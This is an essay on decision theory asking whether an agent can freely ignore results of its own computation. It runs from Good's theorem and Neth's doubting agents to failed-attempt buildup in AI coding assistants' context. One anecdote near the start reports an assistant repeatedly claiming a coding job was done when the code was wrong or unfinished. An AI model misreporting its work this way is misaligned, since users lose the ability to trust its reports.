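# Agents that cannot freely disregard the results of their own computation

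## What it takes to ignore a result

Economists say that a good has free disposal when its owner can throw away any surplus at no cost, so having more of it can never hurt. Many arguments about rational agents make the same assumption about thinking. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. These arguments assume that an agent can ignore a useless or misleading result and act as it would have acted without it, so extra thinking takes time and effort but does no other harm. Whether that is true of a given agent depends on what ignoring a result requires.

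Programmers who use AI coding assistants often run into this problem. Gearflow's *The Sunk-Cost Trap in AI Assistants* (2025) is one programmer's account of losing a day to a moderately difficult task. The assistant kept returning wrong or unfinished code while reporting that the job was done. The programmer added agents, background material and constraints, and the code got worse. The next morning the programmer wiped everything, started again and solved the problem in ten minutes. A participant in *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of people who program by talking to an AI, complained that "it will just keep re-giving you the same approach, again, and again". *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which the assistant repeatedly changed the wrong animation parameter while the user corrected it.

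The companies that sell these assistants give matching advice. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its assistant Claude Code, tells users to clear the conversation after two failed corrections, because by then it is "cluttered with failed approaches". IBM's *Context poisoning* warns that the company's assistant, Bob, "does not reliably ignore plausible text just because it is wrong". Anthropic's limit is close to what *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) reports for older models, most of which lost 60 to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. Some of that decline is probably because the bugs left after two attempts are harder to fix.

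Anecdotes like these are weak evidence about causes. The programmer in Conjuring Code's *Do-Over* got much better results in a new session after about a dozen bad rounds, but the new session also began with a written summary of what to build and an instruction to write tests first. New sessions can also fail, as they did when the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto had his assistant try to fix one bug in several sessions, with more specific instructions each time (*Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature*, 2025). Still, the Gearflow case is puzzling if thinking has free disposal. Apart from luck and a possibly better-worded request, the second session differed from the first mainly in lacking a day's worth of work. An assistant that could freely ignore that work should have done at least as well with it as without it.

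### Flour and derelict buildings

Production theory has an exact version of this idea, which *On the theory of a firm* (2010) states separately for outputs and inputs. Outputs are freely disposable if a firm that can make some quantity from its inputs can also make any smaller quantity from them. Inputs are freely disposable if a firm that can make a given output from some quantity of inputs can also make it from any larger quantity. For example, a bakery with a ton of flour can bake whatever it could have baked with half a ton, because it can leave the extra flour unused.

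An old building can lower the value of the land it stands on. Suppose a bare plot would sell for $100,000, but the same plot has a derelict building that costs $30,000 to demolish. The plot is then worth $70,000 to a buyer who wants to build a house, so the owner is poorer for having the building. Deciding never to use it doesn't help, because it stands where the house would go.

People who say that thinking cannot hurt assume that an agent can leave a result unused and be no worse off. Their critics reply that, for some agents, a result can still get in the way even when they don't use it.

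### Information and computation

The formal arguments about free disposal in decision theory began with information, meaning new facts about the world, such as a positive blood test or a survey that finds oil. Computation instead works out what the agent's existing facts imply.

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, separates knowing facts from knowing what follows from them, using a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and otherwise holds $200. The agent knows this rule and knows what a square root is, so it isn't missing any fact about the world. But hardly anyone knows the digit, so hardly anyone knows what is in the box. Standard decision theory cannot represent this situation because it assumes logical omniscience, which means that whoever knows the premises knows everything that follows from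 them. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its classic form, conceded in 1967 that its postulates require that "you should behave in accordance with the logical implications of all that you know". He suspected that any attempt to relax the requirement would end in paradox, but could not prove it. A computation can neither help nor harm a logically omniscient agent, because the agent already has the answer. Whether thinking can hurt is therefore a question only for bounded agents, whose time, memory, attention or computing power is limited.

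Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give an example of information that is valuable only because it saves computation. A safe holds a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits would not change the probabilities of the possible secret numbers, so the usual calculation of the value of information gives zero. But it would cut the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million, and people would plainly pay for that. Halpern and Pass fix the calculation by letting the agent be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as whether a particular number is prime, which makes help with computing a special case of information.

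Treating the result of a computation as information is useful because it lets arguments about information apply to computation as well. However, those arguments usually assume that whatever the agent learns is true, and a bounded agent's computation can give a false result. If a procedure returns "prime", the agent learns for certain only that the procedure returned "prime". How likely the number is to be prime is a further judgment, as Halpern and Pass note, and it depends on how far the agent should trust the procedure. A debugging session involves both computation and information. The assistant's proposed fix is the result of a computation and may be bad, and the failed test that follows is information.

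### Three conditions

An agent disregards a result if it chooses exactly as it would have chosen without running the computation. This standard is stricter than feeling unmoved by the result or saying that one will give it no weight. For example, suppose a woman has two job offers on a Friday and spends the weekend comparing them in a spreadsheet that contains an error.

For her to disregard it, her earlier choice must still be available. If the job she would have taken on Friday went to someone else on Sunday, she cannot go back to it however clearly she sees the error. The mathematics of information depends on this condition. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines a policy as a rule that assigns an action to each signal the agent might receive. The value of deciding with the signal is that of the best policy in the permitted class, and the value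 of deciding without it is that of the best constant policy, one that prescribes the same action whatever the signal. In symbols, with $C$ for the score that a policy earns,

$$V_{\text{with}} = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} C(\delta), \qquad V_{\text{without}} = \max_{\delta \in \Delta_{\text{constant}}} C(\delta).$$

Ignoring the signal means following a constant policy. If $\Delta$ contains every constant policy, the maximum on the left is at least as large as the one on the right, so a free signal cannot have negative value. Without those policies in $\Delta$, this is no longer guaranteed. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, the best-known statement that free evidence cannot hurt, also assumes that the agent's options remain available. Sulganik and Zilcha (1996), in *The Value of Information*, studied the more general case where the set of options depends on the signal.

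The agent must also select the earlier choice. Suppose both jobs are still open on Monday and the woman takes the one that the faulty spreadsheet ranks higher. She could have ignored the spreadsheet, but she saw no reason to because she had not noticed the error. The $\max$ in the formula does not account for this step, since it gives the value of the best policy open to the agent whether or not the agent will follow it.

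Finally, the result must not have changed the process that selects. Suppose the woman finds the error, deletes the file and tries to choose as she would have on Friday. Two days of looking at salaries have made pay matter more to her, and she is using her Monday judgment to work out what she would have picked on Friday. Although both jobs are open and she sincerely means to set the spreadsheet aside, she may still choose differently, and she may have no way of telling that she has.

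Much of the disagreement about whether thinking can hurt comes from people arguing about different conditions. The standard defence of free disposal relies on the first condition, that the old option is still there for the agent to take. Game theorists answer with cases in which other people, knowing what the agent has learned, change what the old option is worth or remove it. Philosophers who study agents that doubt how they will react to evidence are asking which option the agent will select. Most of the psychology, and most of the experiments on language models, concerns the process that makes the selection. A proof that an option remains open is therefore compatible with experiments showing distorted judgment.

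### How language models read their own output

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps, and the input at each step includes the tokens the model has already produced. The input at a given step is called the context. In a conversation, the context grows by turns, each of which comes from the user, the model or a tool the model has called. Many models also write out their working before the answer, in a passage called a chain of thought, and developers train reasoning models to write long ones.

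The model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, stay the same throughout a session. Whatever the model carries over from one turn to the next, it carries in the context. For a coding assistant that is a great deal of text: according to Anthropic's guide, every message, every file the assistant has read and the output of every command. The working usually stays too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, explains that Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, puts the standard design in one line:

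$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

The next context $C_{t+1}$ is the current one with the latest action $a_t$ and its observed outcome $o_t$ appended. If the action was a mistake, the mistake is now part of the model's input.

The model's weights have not changed, but it selects its next action by applying them to a context that now contains the result. If a user tells the model to ignore the result, that adds an instruction to the context but leaves the result there. Researchers can test whether the model then behaves as if the result were absent by running it with and without the result in its context.

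Gumaan tested how a recorded failure affects the actions that six small models write, using models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. He chose an action that would fail at a fixed point in a task, then compared how likely each model was to write it before the attempt and after the transcript had recorded the attempt and its failure. Over four candidate actions, the probability of writing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The same four actions were available before and after the failure, so a change in availability does not explain the increase. Commercial coding assistants are far larger than these models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

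### Erasing a result, and paying for it

To erase a result is to remove it from memory so that no later step can read it. An ideal reasoner wouldn't need to, because it could choose to disregard a bad result and never be swayed by it, even with the result still in memory. An agent that cannot do this may still be able to erase the result, which is unusually easy with a language model because one can delete text from its context. Claude Code has a command for side questions whose answers never enter the conversation history, and another that returns the conversation, the code or both to an earlier point. Rewinding only the conversation leaves the files as they are, so the model may later open a file it damaged before the rewind and read its old mistake there. Rewinding the code does not undo changes the model made through shell commands.

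Deleting a result also removes any useful information in it. When Gumaan let his models work freely, deleted each failed attempt and had them try again, they repeated the failed action 2.6 times as often and completed no more tasks. His probability measurements, which seem to conflict with this, used a different set-up. There he supplied the failing action himself, and it was one the models had been unlikely to write. In the free runs, the model chose the failing action. Deleting the attempt restored the context that had led to it, and a model that always picks the most likely token will then make the same choice again. By the strict definition, the model disregarded its failure perfectly, because it acted as though the attempt had never happened. Free disposal means only that the agent can return to where it was before. Someone fixing a bug wants to remember that a fix failed without being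 drawn to repeat it.

Erasing a model's earlier reasoning can make its work worse, as Anthropic found by accident. In March 2026 it changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made the program clear it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

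An agent that disregards or erases a result doesn't get back the time and energy it spent computing it. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a bet. The agent sees a number and can either say whether it is prime, winning $1,000 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or pass and collect $1. An agent that tests a long number for an hour, then gives up and passes, has disregarded its work completely but has still lost the hour. Software companies face the same trade-off. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 because long thinking made some users wait too long, and raised it again in April when users said they would rather have better answers. Nobody disputes that thinking takes time and energy, but there is dispute over whether having a result could lead an agent to a worse choice than it would have made without it, even if computing the result took neither.

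## The case that ignoring is always possible

Defenders of free disposal argue that a free result can never make an agent expect to choose worse, because whatever the agent learns, it can still do what it was going to do anyway. Savage (1972) wrote in *Foundations of Statistics* that "the person is free to ignore the observation" and regarded this as obvious. The best-known proof is in a note by the statistician I. J. Good (1967).

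Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. Ayer imagined a bet on a horse named Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact plus many others about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence, as some philosophers held, both numbers are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet on the second. Good replied that an agent who uses more evidence expects to do at least as well, and often better. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the puzzle's history back to before the First World War.

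### Good's theorem

An agent has to choose one act from a set $S$, such as a list of possible bets. Before choosing, it can find out which of several possible findings is true, and exactly one of them is. Write $p(E)$ for the probability that the agent now gives to finding $E$. Write $\mathbb{E}[f]$ for the expected utility of an act $f$, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}[f \mid E]$ for the same average calculated with probabilities conditional on $E$. Good proved that

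$$\sum_{E} p(E)\,\max_{f \in S}\mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_{f \in S}\mathbb{E}[f].$$

The left-hand side is the value of learning first and choosing afterwards, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The agent always takes the act with the highest expected utility, and it updates by conditionalization, so its beliefs after learning $E$ equal its earlier beliefs conditional on $E$. The evidence must also be free. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* explains that this means learning changes neither the acts available to the agent nor how much it values each outcome.

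The proof has four steps.

1. Let $f^*$ be the act that the agent would choose now, so that the right-hand side equals $\mathbb{E}[f^*]$.
2. The expected utility of $f^*$ now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible finding: $\mathbb{E}[f^*] = \sum_E p(E)\,\mathbb{E}[f^* \mid E]$.
3. After learning $E$, the agent can still choose $f^*$. The best act at that point is therefore at least as good as $f^*$: $\max_{f \in S}\mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \ge \mathbb{E}[f^* \mid E]$.
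4. Multiply both sides of step 3 by $p(E)$ and add up over all the findings. The left becomes the value of learning first, and the right becomes $\mathbb{E}[f^*]$, by step 2.

Step 3 assumes that the agent is free to ignore what it learns. If learning $E$ made $f^*$ unavailable, the inequality in that step could fail, and so could the rest of the proof. The two values are equal when a single act is best whatever the agent learns, and otherwise learning is worth strictly more. Stanford's *Value-of-Information*, a teaching slide for AI students, states that free information cannot make you worse off and that it has no value if it will not change your decision.

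Savage makes the same point by counting. A shopper can buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes, and may taste a few first, with five possible results. If the shopper decides in advance how much to buy after each result, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible plans. In four of these, the shopper ignores the taste and always buys the same amount. Since these four are among the 1,024, the best plan cannot be worse than the best of the four. With Savage's numbers, buying one pound without tasting is worth 1 unit of utility, while the best plan, in which the shopper buys more the better the grapes taste, is worth about 1.26.

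Savage's shopper chooses a plan before tasting anything, so the taste's effect on the shopper's judgment doesn't matter. Good's agent chooses after seeing the evidence. The two arguments are equivalent only if the agent will later choose what it would have planned, as updateless decision rules require.

Evidence that seems harmless to learn can make a person's life worse. Savage describes a sick person who could find out whether the illness is mortal. This person can live fairly cheerfully with the fear of dying soon, but would spend the remaining time in agony if death were certain. The knowledge would change what the rest of life is worth, so the theorem does not apply, and Savage thought that refusing to find out could be quite rational.

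### A bet on two horses

Neth illustrates the theorem with a race between horse A and horse B. A bet on either horse pays $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 if it doesn't. The bettor can also choose not to bet, which is worth $0. At first the horses seem equally likely to win, so either bet has an expected value of $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = -\tfrac12$ dollars, and the bettor should not bet.

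Now the bettor can listen to an accurate weather report. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and B has a 3/4 chance in the sun. After a report of rain, a bet on A is worth $\tfrac34 \cdot 1 - \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = \tfrac14$, and a bet on B is worth the same after a report of sunshine. Listening therefore raises the expected value from 0 to 1/4.

With three acts and two possible reports, the bettor has nine policies, with these expected values in dollars:

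| | Sun: bet on A | Sun: bet on B | Sun: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain: bet on A** | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| **Rain: bet on B** | −5/4 | −1/2 | −5/8 |
| **Rain: stay out** | −5/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The policies that ignore the report lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and the best of them is worth $0. Good's theorem guarantees that the best of all nine policies is worth at least that much. It gives no such guarantee for the other policies, and a bettor who always backed the horse the report didn't favor would expect to lose $1.25.

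A less informative report would be worthless but harmless. A bet makes money on average only if the horse's chance of winning is above 2/3. If learning the weather raised that chance from 1/2 to only 3/5, the bettor would listen to the report and still not bet.

### Worse in fact

Even the best policy in the table loses $2 one time in four, whereas a bettor who stays out loses nothing. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns what the agent can expect before learning. True evidence can be misleading, and a good decision based on it can turn out badly.

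*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example in which learning something true leaves you worse off. You think it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 units of utility, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. Going out therefore has an expected value of 7, so you would stay in. Then you learn that it isn't raining. The expected value of going out rises to 10, so you go, find that it is windy and end up with 6 units instead of 8. If it had been sunny, you would have gained 6, and if you had learned that it was raining, you would have stayed in and lost nothing. Before you learn whether it is raining, the expected gain from finding out is therefore $(6 - 2 + 0)/3$, or about 1.3 units.

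The expectation in the theorem also uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a bettor has the horses mixed up, and A is really the one that does well in the sun. The bettor still values the report at 25 cents, but following it loses an average of $1.25 a race, so the bettor would do better to ignore it. Good's theorem still holds, because it concerns the gain the bettor expects, not the actual result.

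One bad outcome after a lot of thinking therefore does not count against the defenders' case. A worse average over many trials would show that the agent either had mistaken beliefs or did not meet the theorem's conditions, though it would not refute the mathematics.

### From Ramsey to Good

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had a proof in the 1920s, but it did not appear in print until sixty years after his death. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, considers how well an agent can expect to do as the probability of some unknown proposition varies. In the horse race, let $q$ be the probability that A wins. A bet on A is then worth $3q - 2$, a bet on B is worth $1 - 3q$ and staying out is worth 0. On a graph each act is a straight line, and an agent that takes the best act follows whichever line is highest:

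$$\phi(q) = \max(3q - 2,\; 1 - 3q,\; 0).$$

This curve is flat in the middle and rises towards both ends. At $q = \tfrac12$ its height is 0. The weather report moves the bettor to $q = \tfrac14$ or $q = \tfrac34$, where the height is 1/4. A straight line joining those two points passes 1/4 above the curve at $q = \tfrac12$, and that gap is the value of the report. The gap can never be negative, because the curve is the highest of several straight lines and so cannot bend downwards.

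The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson was the first to publish such an argument, in 1931. Torsell explains it with a bag of coins whose colours show how biased they are. Someone who sees each coin's colour before betting on it can do at least as well as someone who doesn't, because they can always make the bet the uninformed bettor would make, and they pass it up only for one that is at least as good. Hosiasson gave two versions of the argument. In the first, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match how often the coins actually land heads, and concluded that the informed bettor ends up with at least as much. In the second, she dropped that assumption and concluded only that the informed bettor expects to do at least as well.

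Savage proved a version of the result in 1954, and Good acknowledged partial anticipations by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and by Lindley in 1965. Good thought his note's main contribution was connecting Ayer's puzzle with rational choice, which he said seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had failed to do. Torsell points out that Ramsey and Hosiasson had seen the connection more than thirty years earlier.

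Ayer had asked about evidence the agent already has, but the theorem is about evidence it could gather. Good therefore treated existing evidence as a record and each consultation of it as a new observation. An agent should keep consulting the record as long as doing so uses no resources. In this account, the agent can also leave the record unread.

In 1951 and 1953 the mathematician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another. Source B is a garbled version of source A if adding random noise to A's signals reproduces B's. For example, a bad phone line might turn "rain" into "sun" one time in ten. Blackwell proved that A is at least as valuable as B to every agent that maximises expected utility, in every decision, exactly when B is a garbled version of A. Part of the proof is that someone who hears the clear weather report can add the noise by rolling dice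 and then act as a listener on the bad line would, so the clear report is at least as valuable. Good's theorem is the special case in which B always gives the same signal and so provides no information, since such a source is a garbled version of every other. Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of sources unranked. For example, a weather report may be more useful than a vet's report for betting on a horse but less useful for buying one.

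### Imitating a smaller budget

Good also wrote about beliefs that change through thought alone, under the name "dynamic probability". Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, proves that the theorem covers them too, provided that the agent trusts the thinking it is about to do. If the agent supposes that it will end up 70% confident of some claim, then on that supposition it must now be 70% confident of the claim. In symbols, for any claim $q$ and any level of confidence $x$,

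$$p\big(q \mid p_{\text{later}}(q) = x\big) = x.$$

How the thinking works makes no difference. The condition fails for someone who knows that an evening of planning always leaves them too confident that a project will finish on time. When the thinking is about mathematics, the agent must also be able to have degrees of belief in mathematical facts, as Halpern and Pass allow.

Another argument does without trust. Suppose two copies of a chess program have different time limits, one ten seconds a move and the other sixty. The second copy can stop after ten seconds and play the move that the first would play. In general, let $\Pi_b$ be the set of procedures that finish within $b$ steps, and let $V(\pi)$ be the average score that procedure $\pi$ earns. Every procedure that finishes within $b$ steps also finishes within a larger limit $b'$, so $\Pi_b$ is contained in $\Pi_{b'}$ and

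$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{b'}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_b} V(\pi).$$

This holds even if everything the program computes after ten seconds is wrong. The score can also be the program's actual average score, so mistaken beliefs do not weaken this argument the way they weaken Good's.

However, a program that stops after ten seconds has no later result to ignore. The inequality shows that having more time need not hurt, but using that time is guaranteed to be harmless only if the program can run for the full sixty seconds and still play the move it had chosen after ten. It can do this by storing that move where the later computation cannot overwrite it, which takes a few bytes of memory.

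The imitation then needs the same three conditions as the woman with two job offers. The stored move must still be available, and as good as it was. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but lights it early to check that it is dry, using it up. The program must also select the stored move when the later one is worse. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusions from the evidence but picks the act with the lowest expected utility.

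Finally, the extra fifty seconds must not have altered the process that selects the move. A rule of always playing the stored move would guarantee this, but it would make the extra time useless. To use good results and ignore bad ones, the program has to tell them apart. A chess program can leave that to a separate routine that the search cannot modify. Like the woman on Monday, a person who wrote down an earlier answer would have to decide whether to return to it using judgment that may have changed since.

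### Look before you leap

Some theorists reverse Good's argument by treating the value of free evidence as common sense and rejecting theories of rational choice that conflict with it. In a 2008 passage that Neth quotes, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked whether it is reasonable to require that such a theory never permit paying to avoid free data. If so, they wrote, the only theory they knew that met this requirement was Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved set of starting probabilities.

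Free disposal explains why the test is attractive. An agent that can freely ignore data gains nothing by paying not to see them. Several rivals of standard expected utility theory nevertheless allow such payments, and Neth lists critics who count this against those theories. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected in 2009 to theories that permit an aversion to unknown odds, because those theories also justify an aversion to information that most economists would call "absurd or irrational". Lara Buchak, who developed a theory that lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, accepts that it can assign a negative value to free information and considers this a serious drawback. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds compelling both the test and the view that a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs, such as a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. However, Good's theorem does not hold for such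 agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them, also fails the test. Skyrms shows this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box or both that box and a clear one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, since doing so is evidence that the million is there. Suppose someone first offers it a free look inside, and the predictor is just as reliable for people who get this offer. After looking, the agent will take both boxes whatever it sees, because that gets it $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. Although it could look and still take one box, it expects to take both, which is evidence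 that the opaque box is empty, so it would rather not look.

Not everyone accepts the test. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem seems like a platitude but may be false. They advise instead making your act depend on the answer to a question, which looking first achieves only in some cases. Neth objects that even standard expected utility theory passes the test only if agents are certain that they will update by conditionalization. An agent with some doubt about that can be rationally required to refuse free evidence. If Neth is right, critics who fault a rival theory for allowing a refusal would have to show that it allows one even to an agent that fully trusts its own future reasoning.

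## Rational agents who doubt how they will react

To put a value on learning something, an agent has to predict what it will choose afterwards, which depends on what it will then believe. Good's proof assumes the agent is certain that it will conditionalize. Neth's objection depends on whether a rational agent can doubt that it will.

The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize, whether or not it does. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent that always conditionalizes but isn't sure that it will. It does apply to an agent that is certain it will conditionalize and then fails to, so that agent mistakenly expects to gain from learning.

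### Reasons for doubt

Whether someone will conditionalize tomorrow is a fact about the world, and Neth sees no reason why rationality should require certainty about it. A stroke could stop them from conditionalizing, and so could the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin that has just landed heads is more likely to land tails next. Someone who remembers committing the fallacy has even more reason to doubt that they will conditionalize.

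An agent that gives an event zero probability and updates by conditionalization will also stay certain that the event won't happen, whatever it learns. Suppose you were certain that you would always conditionalize, and then learned that you had just taken a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy. You would have to stay certain, which seems unreasonable.

The good arguments for conditionalizing show at most that an agent should do it, or should plan to. The agent can still doubt that it will, just as a runner can plan to finish a 10K race while thinking there is some chance of dropping out.

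*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds a reason that applies even to AI agents with a great deal of computing power. Conditionalization is NP-hard, even to approximate, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. These results concern the hardest cases, and an agent may have no trouble with easy ones. But Neth's argument requires only some chance of failure, and a bounded agent may miscalculate how much weight a result deserves.

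### Ann's coins

In Neth's first example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a fair coin. As in the horse race, a bet on either outcome wins $1 if it is right and loses $2 if it is wrong. Either bet has an expected value of $-\tfrac12$ dollars, so Ann would rather not bet, which is worth $0. She can decide now or after seeing the first flip.

If Ann conditionalizes, the first flip will make no difference to her. But she thinks there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second flip will differ from the first. The bet on that outcome will then seem to be worth $0.9 \cdot 1 - 0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.7$ dollars, and she will take it. By her present beliefs it is still worth $-\tfrac12$. Looking at the first flip is therefore worth

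$$\varepsilon \cdot \left(-\tfrac12\right) + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 = -\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

If she has a 10% chance of committing the fallacy, looking costs her five cents on average. She has nothing to gain from looking, so she should refuse.

In the second example, the first flip is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, so seeing it land heads once raises the probability of heads on the next flip to 2/3, and the same holds for tails. Ann can stay out, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or make a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first flip, no option has an expected value above $0. After she sees heads, a small bet on heads has an expected value of $\tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$, and a large one has an expected value of $\tfrac23 \cdot 2 - \tfrac13 \cdot 10 = -2$. If she is sure to conditionalize, she will make the small bet, and seeing the first flip is worth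 a third of a dollar.

This time Ann worries about overreacting. With probability $\varepsilon$ she will become far too confident that the coin will land the same way again, and will make the large bet. Neth sets her mistaken confidence at 90%, but at exactly that level the two bets tie at 80 cents, so suppose that it is 95%. The large bet will then seem to be worth $1.40 and the small one only 90 cents. Looking is worth

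$$\tfrac13(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon,$$

which is negative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. If Ann puts the chance of overreacting at 5%, she should look, because she expects to gain about 22 cents. If she puts it at 20%, she should pay up to 13 cents to avoid seeing the flip.

In both examples the safe choice stays available. After seeing the first flip, Ann can still stay out, and staying out is still worth $0. The flip hasn't changed the payoffs or how much she cares about money, so it is free information in Good's sense. But she may not stay out, because another bet may look better to her by then. She can't count on throwing away what she learns at no cost, so she lacks free disposal even though the old option remains open.

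Ann may never make either error, since her doubt alone is enough to make looking a bad idea. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers agents that do misread evidence, and notes that overreaction can lead to errors so serious that an agent would have done better with no information. Such an agent may still value the information, because it judges by its own distorted beliefs. Ann judges before she looks, while her beliefs are still sound.

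### The value of information for an agent with doubts

Good's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best act after each finding. Neth's more general formula uses all the acts the agent might choose, weighted by how likely it is to choose them:

$$\sum_{E} p(E)\sum_{i} p(\text{choose } f_i \mid E)\;\mathbb{E}[f_i \mid E]\;-\;\max_{f \in S}\mathbb{E}[f].$$

All the probabilities and expectations are the agent's present ones. In this form, the formula assumes that the agent's departures from conditionalization are unrelated to which act is best. A clairvoyant who saw the first flip and foresaw the second would also depart from conditionalization, but would profit from it.

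For an agent that is certain to conditionalize, the formula gives the same value as Good's. Under the same assumption, doubt can never raise the value of information. Neth also proves that for any agent with any doubt, information has negative value for some set of options. For example, suppose a forecast justifies 60% confidence in rain, but you might react by becoming 70% confident. A bet on rain that wins $35 or loses $65 breaks even at 65%. At 60% it is worth −$5, and at 70% it seems worth $5, so you will take it only if you overreact. If your only alternative is not betting, reading the forecast can't help you and might hurt you.

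So being very confident of conditionalizing isn't enough to save Good's conclusion. However, the proof shows only that some such bet exists. A person who is 99% sure of reacting well will usually gain from free information, unless reacting badly would lead to a very harmful mistake. Neth's summary is that "it depends" and that the value of information is sometimes negative.

Neth thinks this kind of doubt explains some familiar habits. Many teachers grade papers without looking at the students' names. A student's A on the last paper is some evidence about the quality of the next one, so a perfect reasoner would have no need to avoid the name. But a teacher may expect to give the earlier grade too much weight. Patients have a similar reason to decline some medical tests. Before a blood test, you might think that a rise in some marker since last year would mean little if it stayed in the normal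 range. But once you see the rise, you may suspect a trend and ask for more tests or treatment you don't need.

People also avoid medical tests because they dread bad news or distrust doctors, and Neth has no conclusive argument that doubt about how they will react explains the avoidance. Blind grading is probably the better example, since few teachers dread learning a student's name.

### Why Ann cannot just ignore the flip

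A defender of free disposal can reply that any harm to Ann comes from the bad reasoner she might become, not from the flip. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele express the intuition behind this reply in *Can free evidence be bad?*, writing that any sensible person "would surely ignore" unhelpful evidence instead of paying to avoid it. If Ann ignored the flip, she would be no worse off for having looked at it.

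But Ann has to decide now whether to look, and she can't make herself a better reasoner by deciding to be one. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about people who expect to act wrongly later. Some think they should do what would be best if they went on to act well, and others think they should do what is best given how they will really act. Neth sides with the second group by having Ann predict her later choices and take the prediction into account. Someone in the first group could tell her to look and then stay out, but that advice wouldn't change her expected loss from looking.

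Neth's result covers an agent that is certain its later self will be rational but is unsure whether rationality requires conditionalization. Some philosophers argue that other rules lead to the truth faster in some circumstances. An agent that takes this argument seriously might expect its later self to follow such a rule without making a mistake, yet choose bets that look bad to the agent now.

A better reply is that Ann could bind herself. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens and stay on his ship, but knew their song would make him jump overboard, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Ahmed and Salow describe a less painful method, in which a computer bets by a rule its owner chose beforehand. In the second example, Ann could program the computer to make a small bet on whichever side came up first. She would gain the full third of a dollar however she reacted to the flip. If her chance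 of overreacting is 10%, looking without the computer is worth 10 cents to her, so she should be willing to pay up to 23 cents for the program.

Free information is harmless to an agent with such a device, but an agent that needs the device doesn't have free disposal without it. Before looking at the flip, Ann had to make sure that her reaction couldn't affect the bet, which is different from ignoring the flip. She also had to decide in advance what to do after each possible result. That is easy when the only results are heads and tails, but much harder when an agent starts a long piece of reasoning because it can't foresee where the reasoning will lead. Committing to the earlier choice whatever it finds would make the reasoning useless, as with the chess program that always plays its stored move.

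Neth assumes that Ann chooses only among bets, and one could object that this is too narrow. If her options also included adopting particular beliefs after the flip, one can argue that if she is certain to choose the best option, she is also certain to conditionalize. Neth acknowledges this argument but keeps the restriction to bets. That seems right for people, who can't usually become 67% confident of something just because it would be useful. Bradley and Steele likewise count as options only what an agent can do at the time, which excludes plans for later acts. Odysseus would most like to sail past untied and stay on board, but he can't choose that today because staying on board isn't under his control yet.

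The disagreement is partly about how to describe Ann's case. In Iskandar's terms, a defender could say that Ann's permitted policies don't include looking and then staying out whatever she sees. That would save the claim that information can't hurt an agent able to ignore it, but it would also mean that an agent can be unable to ignore a result even though it still has all its old options.

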